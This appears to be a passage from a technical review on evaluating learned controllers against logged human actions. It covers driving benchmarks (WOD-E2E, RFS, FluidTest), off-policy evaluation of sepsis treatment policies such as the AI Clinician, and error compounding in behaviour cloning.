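For example, in one state the operator might set the valve to 60% and the controller might set it to 80%, giving peak reactor temperatures of 352 K and 349 K respectively. Both are well below the 365 K at which runaway begins, so the 20-point gap between the actions doesn't affect safety. In another state, the operator's setting of 88% keeps the peak at 363 K, but the controller's setting of 85% lets the reactor run away. Comparing consequences correctly ranks the second disagreement as worse, even though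 the actions differ by only 3 points. It can also show that the controller did better than the human, in which case $g(s)$ is negative.

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses a related measure, regret, for a controller that decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice available in that state. For a request for fabricated supporting documents, human ratings gave losses of 0.1 for declining, 0.5 for asking and 0.8 for assisting. The regret was therefore 0.4 for asking and 0.7 for assisting, although under raw agreement either would count as one disagreement with a person who declined.

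Averaging regret brings back the problem of rare states. Li and Shen note that a rare state can violate a limit meant to hold in every state while adding little to the average. If one state in 10,000 has a regret of 0.7, it adds 0.00007 to the average. An evaluator who compares consequences should still report rare states separately, along with the largest regret.

The main weakness is that the evaluator has to predict the consequences. A reward model led one of Chan and colleagues' controllers into thermal runaway, and an evaluator who used the same model would also have rated a coolant setting of 400 K higher than the settings in the log. The evaluator needs a separate model, preferably one based on the physics of the process, and still has to check it in states that the log doesn't cover.

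### WOD-E2E: collecting rare driving scenes

The most detailed public attempt to measure agreement in rare states comes from the self-driving company Waymo. From March to May 2025, it ran its first challenge for driving systems that plan directly from camera images (Waymo, 2025). That October, Xu and colleagues described the dataset, called the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E). It contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but these segments would last about 22.) Scenes include a pedestrian falling off a scooter, a construction zone during a marathon and a flock of birds on the road.

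The Waymo team found these scenes by combining automatic rules with a search by a multimodal language model. The rules used existing labels for nearby vehicles, people and road layout to look for events such as a car cutting across the lane. In a check on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the original driving. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, but the mileage figures support the higher number.

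The scenes are rare in Waymo's overall driving, but they are not necessarily out of distribution for every system in the challenge, because developers could train on the 2,037 training segments, which came from the same search, and add other public data.

For each scene, labelers watched the video and chose a critical moment at which the planner has to act. They looked for the earliest frame that showed the event, but also had instructions to pick one in which the car had already begun to respond, for example by starting to brake. The planner receives the car's speed, acceleration and path over the preceding seconds, so its input may already contain a hint of the right response, which would make the test easier than noticing the hazard unaided.

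The segments also come from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving, so comparing a planner with the recorded path would sometimes measure its agreement with Waymo's software rather than with a human driver.

### The Rater Feedback Score

Xu and colleagues had people rate several possible paths, then scored planners by how close they came to a highly rated one. They wanted a measure that, unlike average displacement error (ADE) against a single path, allows more than one good response. They also considered rule-based driving scores unsuitable, partly because these need the position of every obstacle, which is difficult to define for a flock of birds.

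An existing prediction model generated up to 64 paths for each critical moment. Software sorted them by features such as speed and lane changes and kept a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. Raters then chose three, including at least one they considered appropriate, and rated them. The rated paths approximate the set of acceptable actions, but they can't include a good response that the model never generated.

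Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when a path had several problems. A path whose only fault was a near miss would get 8, the same as a safe path with unnecessary braking and slow progress. Two 2-point faults would leave 6, unless the rater deducted extra. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

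The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares the planner's path with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. A rectangle called a trust region surrounds each rated position. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, it extends 1.0 metre to each side and 4.0 metres forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The limits shrink steadily at lower speeds, down to half these values below 1.4 metres per second.

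A planned position inside the trust region gets the rated path's full score $s$. Outside it, the score falls off exponentially:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the errors along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are their limits. Suppose a rated path has a score of 8, and after 3 seconds the planner is 1.2 metres to one side of it, where $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ is 1.0 metre. If $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ is within its limit, the score at that moment is 8 × 0.1^0.2 = 5.05. At a lower speed, where $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ is 0.75 metres, the same error would give 8 × 0.1^0.6 = 2.01.

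RFS also has a floor of 4, which would replace the 2.01 if the planner did no better at 5 seconds. In one example, all three rated paths turned left, the planner turned right, and its score was 4. A planner that drove into a wall could get the same score as one that took a safe path nobody had rated.

Published descriptions of the formula differ on which of the three rated paths sets the planner's score. Xu and colleagues use the path that gives the highest score, while Waymo's challenge page uses the closest path. Trust regions can overlap, so a plan might be inside the regions of two paths rated 10 and 5 but closer to the path rated 5. It would get 10 under Xu and colleagues' description and 5 under Waymo's.

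Papers also disagree about when to apply the floor. Xu and colleagues average the scores at 3 and 5 seconds and then raise any result below 4 to 4. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a planner that entered the challenge, applies the floor at each moment and then averages. The challenge page sets a floor for paths outside the trust regions but does not specify the order. If a planner scores 8 at 3 seconds and 1 at 5 seconds, averaging first gives 4.5 and applying the floor first gives 6.0. Applying the floor first is more lenient towards plans that begin well and go wrong later. RFS values from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless they come from the same scoring code.

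### RFS and displacement error

To check RFS, Xu and colleagues gave a simple planner features they expected to help in rare scenes. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on the new dataset, to 7.30 with images from more cameras, and to 7.39 when it could sample several plans. This is the order they predicted, but the total gain was only 0.25 points, and they report no margin of error. A planner can also improve on RFS without becoming safer.

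RFS and ADE were only loosely related across 19 challenge entries. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most other entries. HMVLM had an RFS near the top despite a worse ADE than many entries.

A later results table by Li and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Across its 13 entries, the correlation between RFS and ADE over five seconds is −0.83, so planners with smaller errors tend to get higher ratings, but the correlation weakens to −0.43 when one very weak planner is excluded. ADE in this challenge measures distance from the top-rated path rather than the recorded drive, so even two measures built on the same human ratings can rank planners differently.

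The challenge ranking averages RFS over 11 types of scene, so rare types count as much as common ones. The average doesn't show how a controller's scores differ between types. HMVLM scored 7.74 overall, but 8.67 in construction zones and 7.39 in scenes with cyclists.

Developers can also train a planner directly on the measure. Poutine, one of the strongest entries, was trained by reinforcement learning with RFS as the reward and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, trained with ADE as the reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when its reward matches the evaluation. The two systems also had different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Once developers train on a score, a high value is weaker evidence of anything beyond the score itself, because the planner may have learned to exploit the score's flaws, such as its equal treatment of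 a near miss and two minor faults.

### FluidTest

By 2026 the leading results were very close. Li and colleagues list four entries between 7.99 and 8.05. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks like this are saturated, so they no longer separate strong planners and may hide dangerous failures. The paper adds that three rated paths are too few to cover what a modern planner might do, and that a single number doesn't explain what went wrong.

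Their replacement, FluidTest, asks whether the planner's departure from the recorded "expert" path adds a danger that the expert path did not have. People see both paths drawn on the camera images and answer yes, no or not sure. A set of AI models then assigns each added danger to one or more of 32 categories, based on California's official driver handbook, and checks the evidence, with people reviewing the cases the models can't resolve. If $Y_s$ is the set of confirmed dangers in scene $s$, the No Additional Threat Rate (NATR) is

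$$\text{NATR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}[Y_s \neq \varnothing]$$

or the share of scenes in which the planner adds no danger. A wide but harmless detour costs nothing, while a small move towards a cyclist counts in full.

Sun and colleagues applied it to 151 scenes from the WOD-E2E validation set. They left out scenes where the future was too uncertain, the expert kept a constant speed, or errors in the camera data made it hard to draw the paths. They tested three planners: their own re-implementation of Poutine, RAP, and an internal planner called VMA.

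| Planner | ADE over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine (re-implementation) | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

The planner closest to the expert path added dangers most often. With 151 scenes, the difference between Poutine and RAP is probably real, but the difference between VMA and RAP could easily be due to chance. Within a single planner's results, though, larger displacement was associated with more danger, especially when measured over five seconds instead of three.

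RFS was a worse indicator of added danger than displacement. Sun and colleagues divided the scenes into ten groups by RFS, and even in the highest group, 40% of scenes had an added danger. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 scenes out of 15, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 64%. In one scene with a perfect RFS of 10, the expert gave way to a cyclist, but neither the top-rated path nor the planner's path did. In another, the expert waited at an intersection while both other paths crept into it.

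Annotators were instructed to answer yes for any plausible added risk, including possible future risks, and the list of dangers includes poor driving quality, so these percentages are not crash rates. A stricter definition would produce lower figures for every planner.

The consistency of the labels also depends on training. Three of the project's researchers gave matching labels in 79% of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.71. These figures are compatible if all three agreed in 79% of scenes, which would mean that any two agreed in about 86%. In the valve example, 86% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.24. Kappa is much higher here because the yes and no labels were more evenly balanced, so chance would produce less agreement. But the figures exclude scenes marked "not sure", and two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Two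 of the three researchers had also been less consistent until the team gave them more examples. High agreement after such training shows that people can learn the project's definition of danger, but not that drivers share it.

Sun and colleagues also argue that NATR is more stable than other measures because different planners fail in the same scenes. They report that the failures of Poutine and RAP overlap by 73% under NATR. For the worst 10% of scenes, the overlap was 56% by ADE and 25% by RFS.

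The comparison is misleading because the sets differ in size. In this analysis, RAP had 63 scenes with an added danger and Poutine had 80. The 46 scenes they shared are 73% of RAP's failures but 57.5% of Poutine's. With sets this large, random choice would put at least 53% of RAP's failures among Poutine's. When Sun and colleagues took the worst half of the scenes by RFS, the overlap was 70%, with 50% expected by chance, so NATR is no more stable than RFS by this test. They object that half of the dataset is no longer a set of unusually hard cases, but the NATR sets also cover about half of it.

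NATR still measures something more relevant than ADE does, and annotators needed only about five to seven seconds per scene. Its main limitation is that it relies on the expert path, so it does not count a danger that the planner shares with the expert. Some WOD-E2E segments were also recorded during autonomous driving, so the expert in those scenes is presumably another machine.

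## Estimating a policy's value from its agreement with logged actions

Most measures of agreement use only the actions in a log, but many logs also record outcomes. A hospital's records, for example, show which drugs each patient received and who survived. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses those outcomes to estimate how patients would do under a different policy. Its most common form weights each patient's outcome by how closely the policy agrees with the clinicians' actions, and it works worst in rare states.

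### Importance sampling

Suppose 100 patients arrive in the same state. Doctors give 80 of them fluids, and 60 of those survive (75%). They give the other 20 a drug that raises blood pressure, and 18 survive (90%). A new policy would choose each treatment half the time. Importance sampling weights each patient by the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment that patient received, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for patients who received fluids and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the others. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is then (60 × 0.625 + 18 × 2.5) / 100 = 82.5%, which is halfway between 75% and 90% because the policy chooses both treatments equally often.

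Most treatments involve several decisions. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a whole history of states and actions is

$$p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

The terms written with $p$ describe how patients arrive and how their bodies respond to treatment. These don't depend on who chose the treatment, so they cancel when the evaluator divides the history's probability under the new policy $\pi_e$ by its probability under the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$. The weight is what remains:

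$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The policy's estimated value is the average of $w_n R_n$ over all $N$ patients, where $R_n$ is patient $n$'s total reward. The evaluator doesn't need a simulator, because the log contains the patients' responses. But hospitals don't record the probability that their doctors would choose each treatment, so the evaluator has to estimate $\pi_b$ from the same log.

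Small samples can produce impossible estimates. Suppose doctors happened to give the second drug to 25 of the 100 patients, 22 of those 25 survived, and the new policy always chooses that drug. Each of the 25 has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the estimated survival rate is 22 × 5 / 100 = 110%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 110 / 125 = 88%. This estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

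### Effective sample size

When a few patients have most of the weight, the estimate is about as uncertain as one from a much smaller log. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

In the original example, the policy that chooses each treatment half the time has an effective sample size of 64 from 100 patients. For a policy that always chooses the second drug, the effective sample size is 20. A policy identical to the doctors' gives every patient a weight of 1 and keeps all 100, so the estimate is most precise for such a policy.

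The longer a history is, the less likely a policy is to match all of it. Suppose a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, agrees with clinicians 30% of the time at each step. If agreement at each step is independent of the others, the policy matches a whole 10-step history with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Histories that don't fully match get a weight of zero. A log of 17,000 patients would contain 0.1 matching histories on average, and an evaluator would need about 17 million patients to expect 100. If the log contained one match, its weight would be about 169,000, so a single patient's survival or death would determine the estimate.

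Evaluators can reduce the problem by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in diabetes treatment, for example, where a policy can earn a reward every few hours for keeping blood sugar in range, but not when the only reward is for survival at the end.

Matches are even scarcer in rare states. If one patient in 1,000 reaches a given state and doctors take the policy's action there 5% of the time, 17,000 records will contain about 17 patients who reached the state and about one who received that action. That patient's treatment would also have to match the policy at every other step.

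### The coverage condition

Importance sampling can only work if doctors sometimes take every action that the policy might take:

$$\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$$

If no doctor has taken the policy's action in a given state, the log contains no outcomes for that action there. The calculation still produces an estimate, which can be badly wrong.

Suppose we want to evaluate a policy of never giving drugs, using a log of 800 mild cases and 200 severe ones. Doctors leave half of the mild patients untreated, and 95% of mild patients survive with or without treatment. Doctors treat every severe patient, and 60% survive, but none would survive untreated. The doctors' overall survival rate is 88%, and the never-treat policy's would be 76%. But only the 400 untreated mild patients have histories that match the never-treat policy, so weighted importance sampling estimates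 its survival rate at 95%. Ordinary importance sampling divides by all 1,000 patients, which in effect gives the severe cases a reward of zero, halfway between survival and death if those count as +100 and −100.

This happened with real records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, which compared several policies for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Under one form of weighted importance sampling, the policy of never treating anyone appeared to be the best. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 preprint, makes the same argument about a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the weights on their histories tend towards zero, and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate.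 The preprint avoids OPE altogether.

The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), the published version of that work, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues found that their policy consistently recommended vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for patients close to death. Doctors had given the drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. One reason is that some families had decided to stop extraordinary measures, and the data did not record these decisions. An evaluator unaware of them could conclude that stopping the drug caused the deaths. No statistical test can confirm that a log is free of such gaps, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what might be missing.

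### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy evaluated this way is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Doctors vary widely in how they use these treatments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) reported that the system's treatment choices had a higher estimated value than those of human clinicians.

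Komorowski and colleagues developed the system on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, then used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort the steps into 750 clusters, which served as the states. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. To keep the policy close to actual practice, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data.

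They built 500 models with different clusterings and chose the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound under weighted importance sampling. In the test hospitals, that policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

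A value of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The training discount factor was 0.99 per step, and Gottesman and colleagues give a rough way to convert such values into death rates. If a typical history lasts 14 steps, as in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% that the test hospitals recorded. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or about 6% if the histories that matched the policy lasted only four steps. Better dosing of two treatments is unlikely to prevent so many deaths, so the estimate probably reflects which patients received weight.

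Komorowski and colleagues also gave a simpler argument that doesn't use importance sampling, in which they compared the dose each patient received with the dose the AI Clinician suggested. Patients received close to the suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the suggested amount of fluid 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the suggestion, and it rose as doses went further above or below it.

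### Why matching doses do not show benefit

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five creators, described the flaw in this argument five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. They trained a similar policy, with 750 clusters and the same 25 dose combinations, and plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. The curve was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the doses matched. They then made the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced similar U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the three policies' curves were indistinguishable.

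The main cause is that doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.05 units for everyone. Mild cases typically receive 0.05 and have a mortality of 5%, while severe cases receive 0.90 and have a mortality of 50%. Mortality then rises with the distance between the dose given and the policy's dose, even though the policy's dose does not depend on the patient's condition. Most of the recommended doses in the real plots were also small. The researchers divided doses into quartiles, and a few patients received very large doses, so the typical doses in every quartile except the highest were close to zero on the scale of the plot. For most patients, the gap between the recommended dose and the dose they received was therefore almost equal to the dose they received.

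Importance weighting also left few patients to estimate from. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had histories that matched the learned policy at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even if all 25 had equal weight, a mortality estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in each direction. The effective sample size could be much lower than 25, because matching patients can have very different weights. If 24 of them had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 20, the effective sample size would be 4.6. A policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

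The learned policy also depended heavily on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted patients into 100 clusters from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A policy's agreement with doctors means little if the same method and data can produce such different recommendations.

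### The defenders' replies

In 2019 Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered it point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. The AI Clinician's creators agreed that this result was misleading, because the estimate included only patients healthy enough to go untreated. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. That rules out a simple preference for untreated patients, but the estimate could still be skewed by other kinds of selection. For example, the 25 patients whose treatment matched Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy had unusually short stays, and a policy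 can select such patients without recommending "no drugs".

Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's preferred action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. When a patient's treatment matches the preferred action in one of those 237 states, that step multiplies the patient's weight by at least 20, and two such steps multiply it by at least 400.

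Coverage also depends on how the evaluator describes a state. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) re-evaluated the AI Clinician by grouping patients around representative cases. In two of these groups, the AI Clinician suggested moderate fluids with a low dose of vasopressors, a combination no patient in either group had received. For a third group of relatively healthy patients, it suggested more fluids, which doctors rarely gave. In repeated estimates, both the AI Clinician and the no-drug policy still appeared better than the doctors.

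Komorowski and colleagues had a stronger answer to Jeter and colleagues' argument that the nearly two-thirds of patients who never received vasopressors had no need for the AI Clinician's advice. They replied that this argument assumes the doctors were right, and they cited a randomised trial in which earlier use of a vasopressor brought shock under control more often than standard care. The trial supports the general idea of starting these drugs sooner, but it did not test the AI Clinician's recommendations. It also measured a short-term outcome, and Komorowski and colleagues warn in the same reply that treatments can improve short-term measures while making survival worse.

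Komorowski and colleagues also tested their model of how patients move between states. It predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' own policy, and the actual mortality was 22.5%. This is reassuring about common treatments, but a model can match the doctors' average outcome and still be wrong about treatments they seldom gave.

In their reply, the AI Clinician team conceded some of the weakness in the dose-matching plot. The plot averaged each patient's dose gaps over time, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. The team made a new plot from the total size of the gaps, which stops them from cancelling out but does not correct for sicker patients tending to receive higher doses. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept that needed prospective testing and was not ready to choose doses for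 patients.

Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their results can't show that the original calculations were wrong. But the objection that sicker patients receive higher doses doesn't depend on their experiment.

### Later work on sepsis and ventilators

Researchers continued to use the dose-matching argument after these criticisms. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) again reports that mortality was mostly lower where the doctors' treatment was close to the model's. Retrospective estimates are also now used to argue for developing such systems. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, cites an estimate that models like the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

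To improve coverage, Nanayakkara and colleagues used nine possible actions instead of 25, so that each would appear often enough in the training data. They also trained an ensemble of models to measure uncertainty. Uncertainty increased as patients deteriorated, partly because the states of sicker patients were uncommon in the log.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, studied ventilator settings for covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. They allowed their policies to move the pressure and oxygen settings by at most one level at a time, partly to prevent large departures from the previous treatment. They produced 138,240 policies from 1,118 admissions, and 17,182 of these had good estimated performance. They then changed how much the reward depended on short-term measures such as oxygenation rather than final outcomes such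 as survival. Of the policies that had looked good, 44% performed poorly under at least some of the new weightings. With so many candidates and so few patients, some policies would also look good by luck.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, used two much larger US databases, with 21,595 and 5,105 stays. Their system, EZ-Vent, is limited to settings that doctors were reasonably likely to choose. They estimated that it would reduce hospital mortality to 12.1% in the larger database and 29.1% in the smaller, and called for prospective trials. But the team had to fill in missing values for two-thirds of the patients in the larger database, and for half of these patients at least 87% of the data was filled in. If a filled-in value hides why a doctor chose a setting, the estimate can be wrong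 even when coverage is good.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also examines how this kind of advice affects doctors' decisions. Experts rated the possible treatments for each patient case, and the highest-rated treatment counted as optimal. The paper compares how often critical care physicians chose the optimal treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the AI. It also uses data on past patients to estimate the value of the AI's recommendations, separately for more and less complex cases. Neither result measures the survival of patients whose doctors received the advice. None of these sepsis and ventilator studies compared patients treated according to a learned policy with patients who received usual care, so they don't show whether the estimated benefits are real.

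### Asking experts about treatments nobody gave

If no doctor took a particular action, an evaluator can ask experts what would probably have happened if one had. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) presents a way to combine these predictions, called counterfactual annotations, with recorded outcomes.

Adding each annotation to the log as if it were another patient would distort the estimate. Suppose a log has one patient in state A, who survived, and one in state B, who died, and the treatment makes no difference in either state. Every policy's estimated survival rate should then be 50%. If an expert correctly predicts that the first patient would also have survived under another treatment, adding that prediction as a third patient can raise the estimate to 67%, because state A now appears twice as common as state B.

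Tang and Wiens instead divide each patient's single unit of weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations. For one decision, with recorded action $a$, reward $r$, and an annotation $g^{\tilde a}$ for each other action $\tilde a$, the estimate from one patient is

$$\hat v = w^{a}\rho^{a}r + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} w^{\tilde a}\rho^{\tilde a}g^{\tilde a}, \qquad \rho^{a} = \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)}$$

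The weights $w$ add up to 1, and $\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)$ is the average share of weight that action $a$ receives in state $s$, from recorded outcomes and annotations together. If every action has an annotation and all the weights are equal, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat v = \pi_e(a \mid s)\,r + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a}\pi_e(\tilde a \mid s)\,g^{\tilde a}$$

For example, a patient received fluids and survived, which counts as 1. An expert predicts that the patient would have had a 90% chance of survival with a vasopressor instead. If the policy would choose fluids 30% of the time and the vasopressor 70% of the time, this patient contributes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 to the estimate of the policy's value.

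The estimate is unbiased if every action the policy might take appears in either the log or the annotations, and the annotations are right on average. With equal weights, a consistent error in the annotations for an action affects the estimate in proportion to how often doctors chose a different action. If they took the action 80% of the time, 20% of the error remains. If they never took it, all of the error remains, because the estimate for that action comes entirely from the experts' opinion.

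When doctors make several decisions in sequence, an annotation has to predict the total future reward if they take the other action now and follow the new policy from then on. Tang and Wiens point out that annotators need not see the policy, which reduces the risk that they will just approve its choices. But annotators who haven't seen the policy can't make this prediction. They can more realistically predict the outcome if doctors take the other action once and then return to usual treatment. The evaluator can try to correct for the difference with a model fitted to the log, although that model is also least reliable where coverage is poor.

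Tang and Wiens tested the method on a sepsis simulator, using 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients each. They compared it with importance sampling that weights each reward only by the decisions before it. The table shows each method's typical error in estimating a policy's value, where rewards range from −1 to 1. It also shows how often each method misjudged whether a policy was at least as good as the one that produced the data.

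| Method | Typical error | Worse policies that passed | Good policies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no annotations | 0.113 | 33.7% | 15.9% |
| Annotations that assume the new policy afterwards | 0.013 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Annotations that assume usual treatment afterwards | 0.070 | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Usual-treatment annotations with a correction | 0.028 | 4.2% | 14.1% |

Annotations improved the estimates even when they were noisy or assumed usual treatment, but without the correction, more than a fifth of the worse policies still passed. The effective sample size didn't reveal this problem because it was 994 out of 1,000 for all three kinds of annotation, even though the typical error was five times as large with uncorrected usual-treatment annotations as with ideal ones. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread, so it can be high when the annotations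 are wrong.

The simulation was also easier than a real log because the policy that generated the data chose a random action 10% of the time, so every action had some chance of appearing. Tang and Wiens tested complete gaps in coverage only in a much simpler problem with two states and two actions. There, ordinary importance sampling estimated a policy's value at about 0.75 when the true value was 1.25, while the method with annotations had no bias.

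Tang and Wiens took all their annotations from simulators and left open how accurately clinicians can predict the results of treatments that a patient never received. Annotating every alternative would be impractical, because clinicians would have to make about 1.2 million predictions for 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each and 25 possible treatments per decision. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some of these predictions and using a model to fill in the rest, which worked well in the simulator. The expert ratings in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* also cover treatments that patients did not receive, but they measure the quality of a decision, and converting them into chances of survival would require separate evidence.

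## Whether step-by-step agreement predicts what happens once the controller acts

An open-loop test can show that a controller agrees with the operator at nearly every recorded moment. To predict from this how the controller will behave when it is in charge, an evaluator has to assume that the agreement also holds in the states the controller's own actions lead to. Small errors can make that assumption false. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that starts slightly off the centre of its lane, drifts a little further with each decision and eventually leaves the road.

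### How errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each step is scored from 0 (no problem) to 1 (as bad as possible), and the human always takes the same action in the same state. In the states that the human reaches at step $t$, the controller chooses a different action from the human with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

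Until its first mistake, the controller has done exactly what the human would do, so it is still in a state that the human reaches. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the log offers no guarantee. In the worst case, step $t$ and every later step cost 1, so the extra cost compared with the human is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon T^2$$

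For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the highest cost a run can have. A controller reaches it only if all its mistakes come at the start. One that is always wrong at the first step and never afterwards, for example, still averages a 1% error rate. If the chance of a mistake is an independent 1% at every step, the worst-case expected cost is about 37. A controller could therefore agree with the human 99% of the time and still spend, on average, more than a third of a run in the worst possible condition.

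The bound contains $T^2$ because a longer run gives the controller more chances to make a mistake and leaves more time for each mistake to do harm. With an error rate of 0.01%, the bound is 1 for a run of 100 steps and 4 for a run of 200.

DAgger trains on human labels for the states the controller itself reaches. Its bound on the extra cost is $u\,\varepsilon' T$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in those states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If mistakes are easy to undo, the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u = 1$ and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1. If a single mistake can add 20 to the total cost even with the human back in charge, the bound is 20. If a mistake at the start can be impossible to undo, $u$ can be 100, and the bound is 100 again.

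The figures of 100 and 1 are both based on a 1% error rate, but cloning's is measured in the states the human reaches and DAgger's in the states the controller reaches. To get the smaller guarantee, an evaluator has to collect human actions for states from the controller's own runs and find out how hard each kind of mistake is to undo. A cooling valve that is 5 points off for a few minutes may do no harm, but shutting off the coolant may start a runaway that no operator can stop.

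### When cloning avoids the penalty, and when it does worse

Foster, Block and Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that cloning can avoid the squared penalty under some conditions. They count whole runs instead of steps. If the controller departs from the human at any point in 1% of runs, the average loss rises by at most 1% of the maximum, or by 1 in a 100-step run where the maximum is 100. A per-step error rate of 1% doesn't guarantee this, because every 100-step run could contain a mistake.

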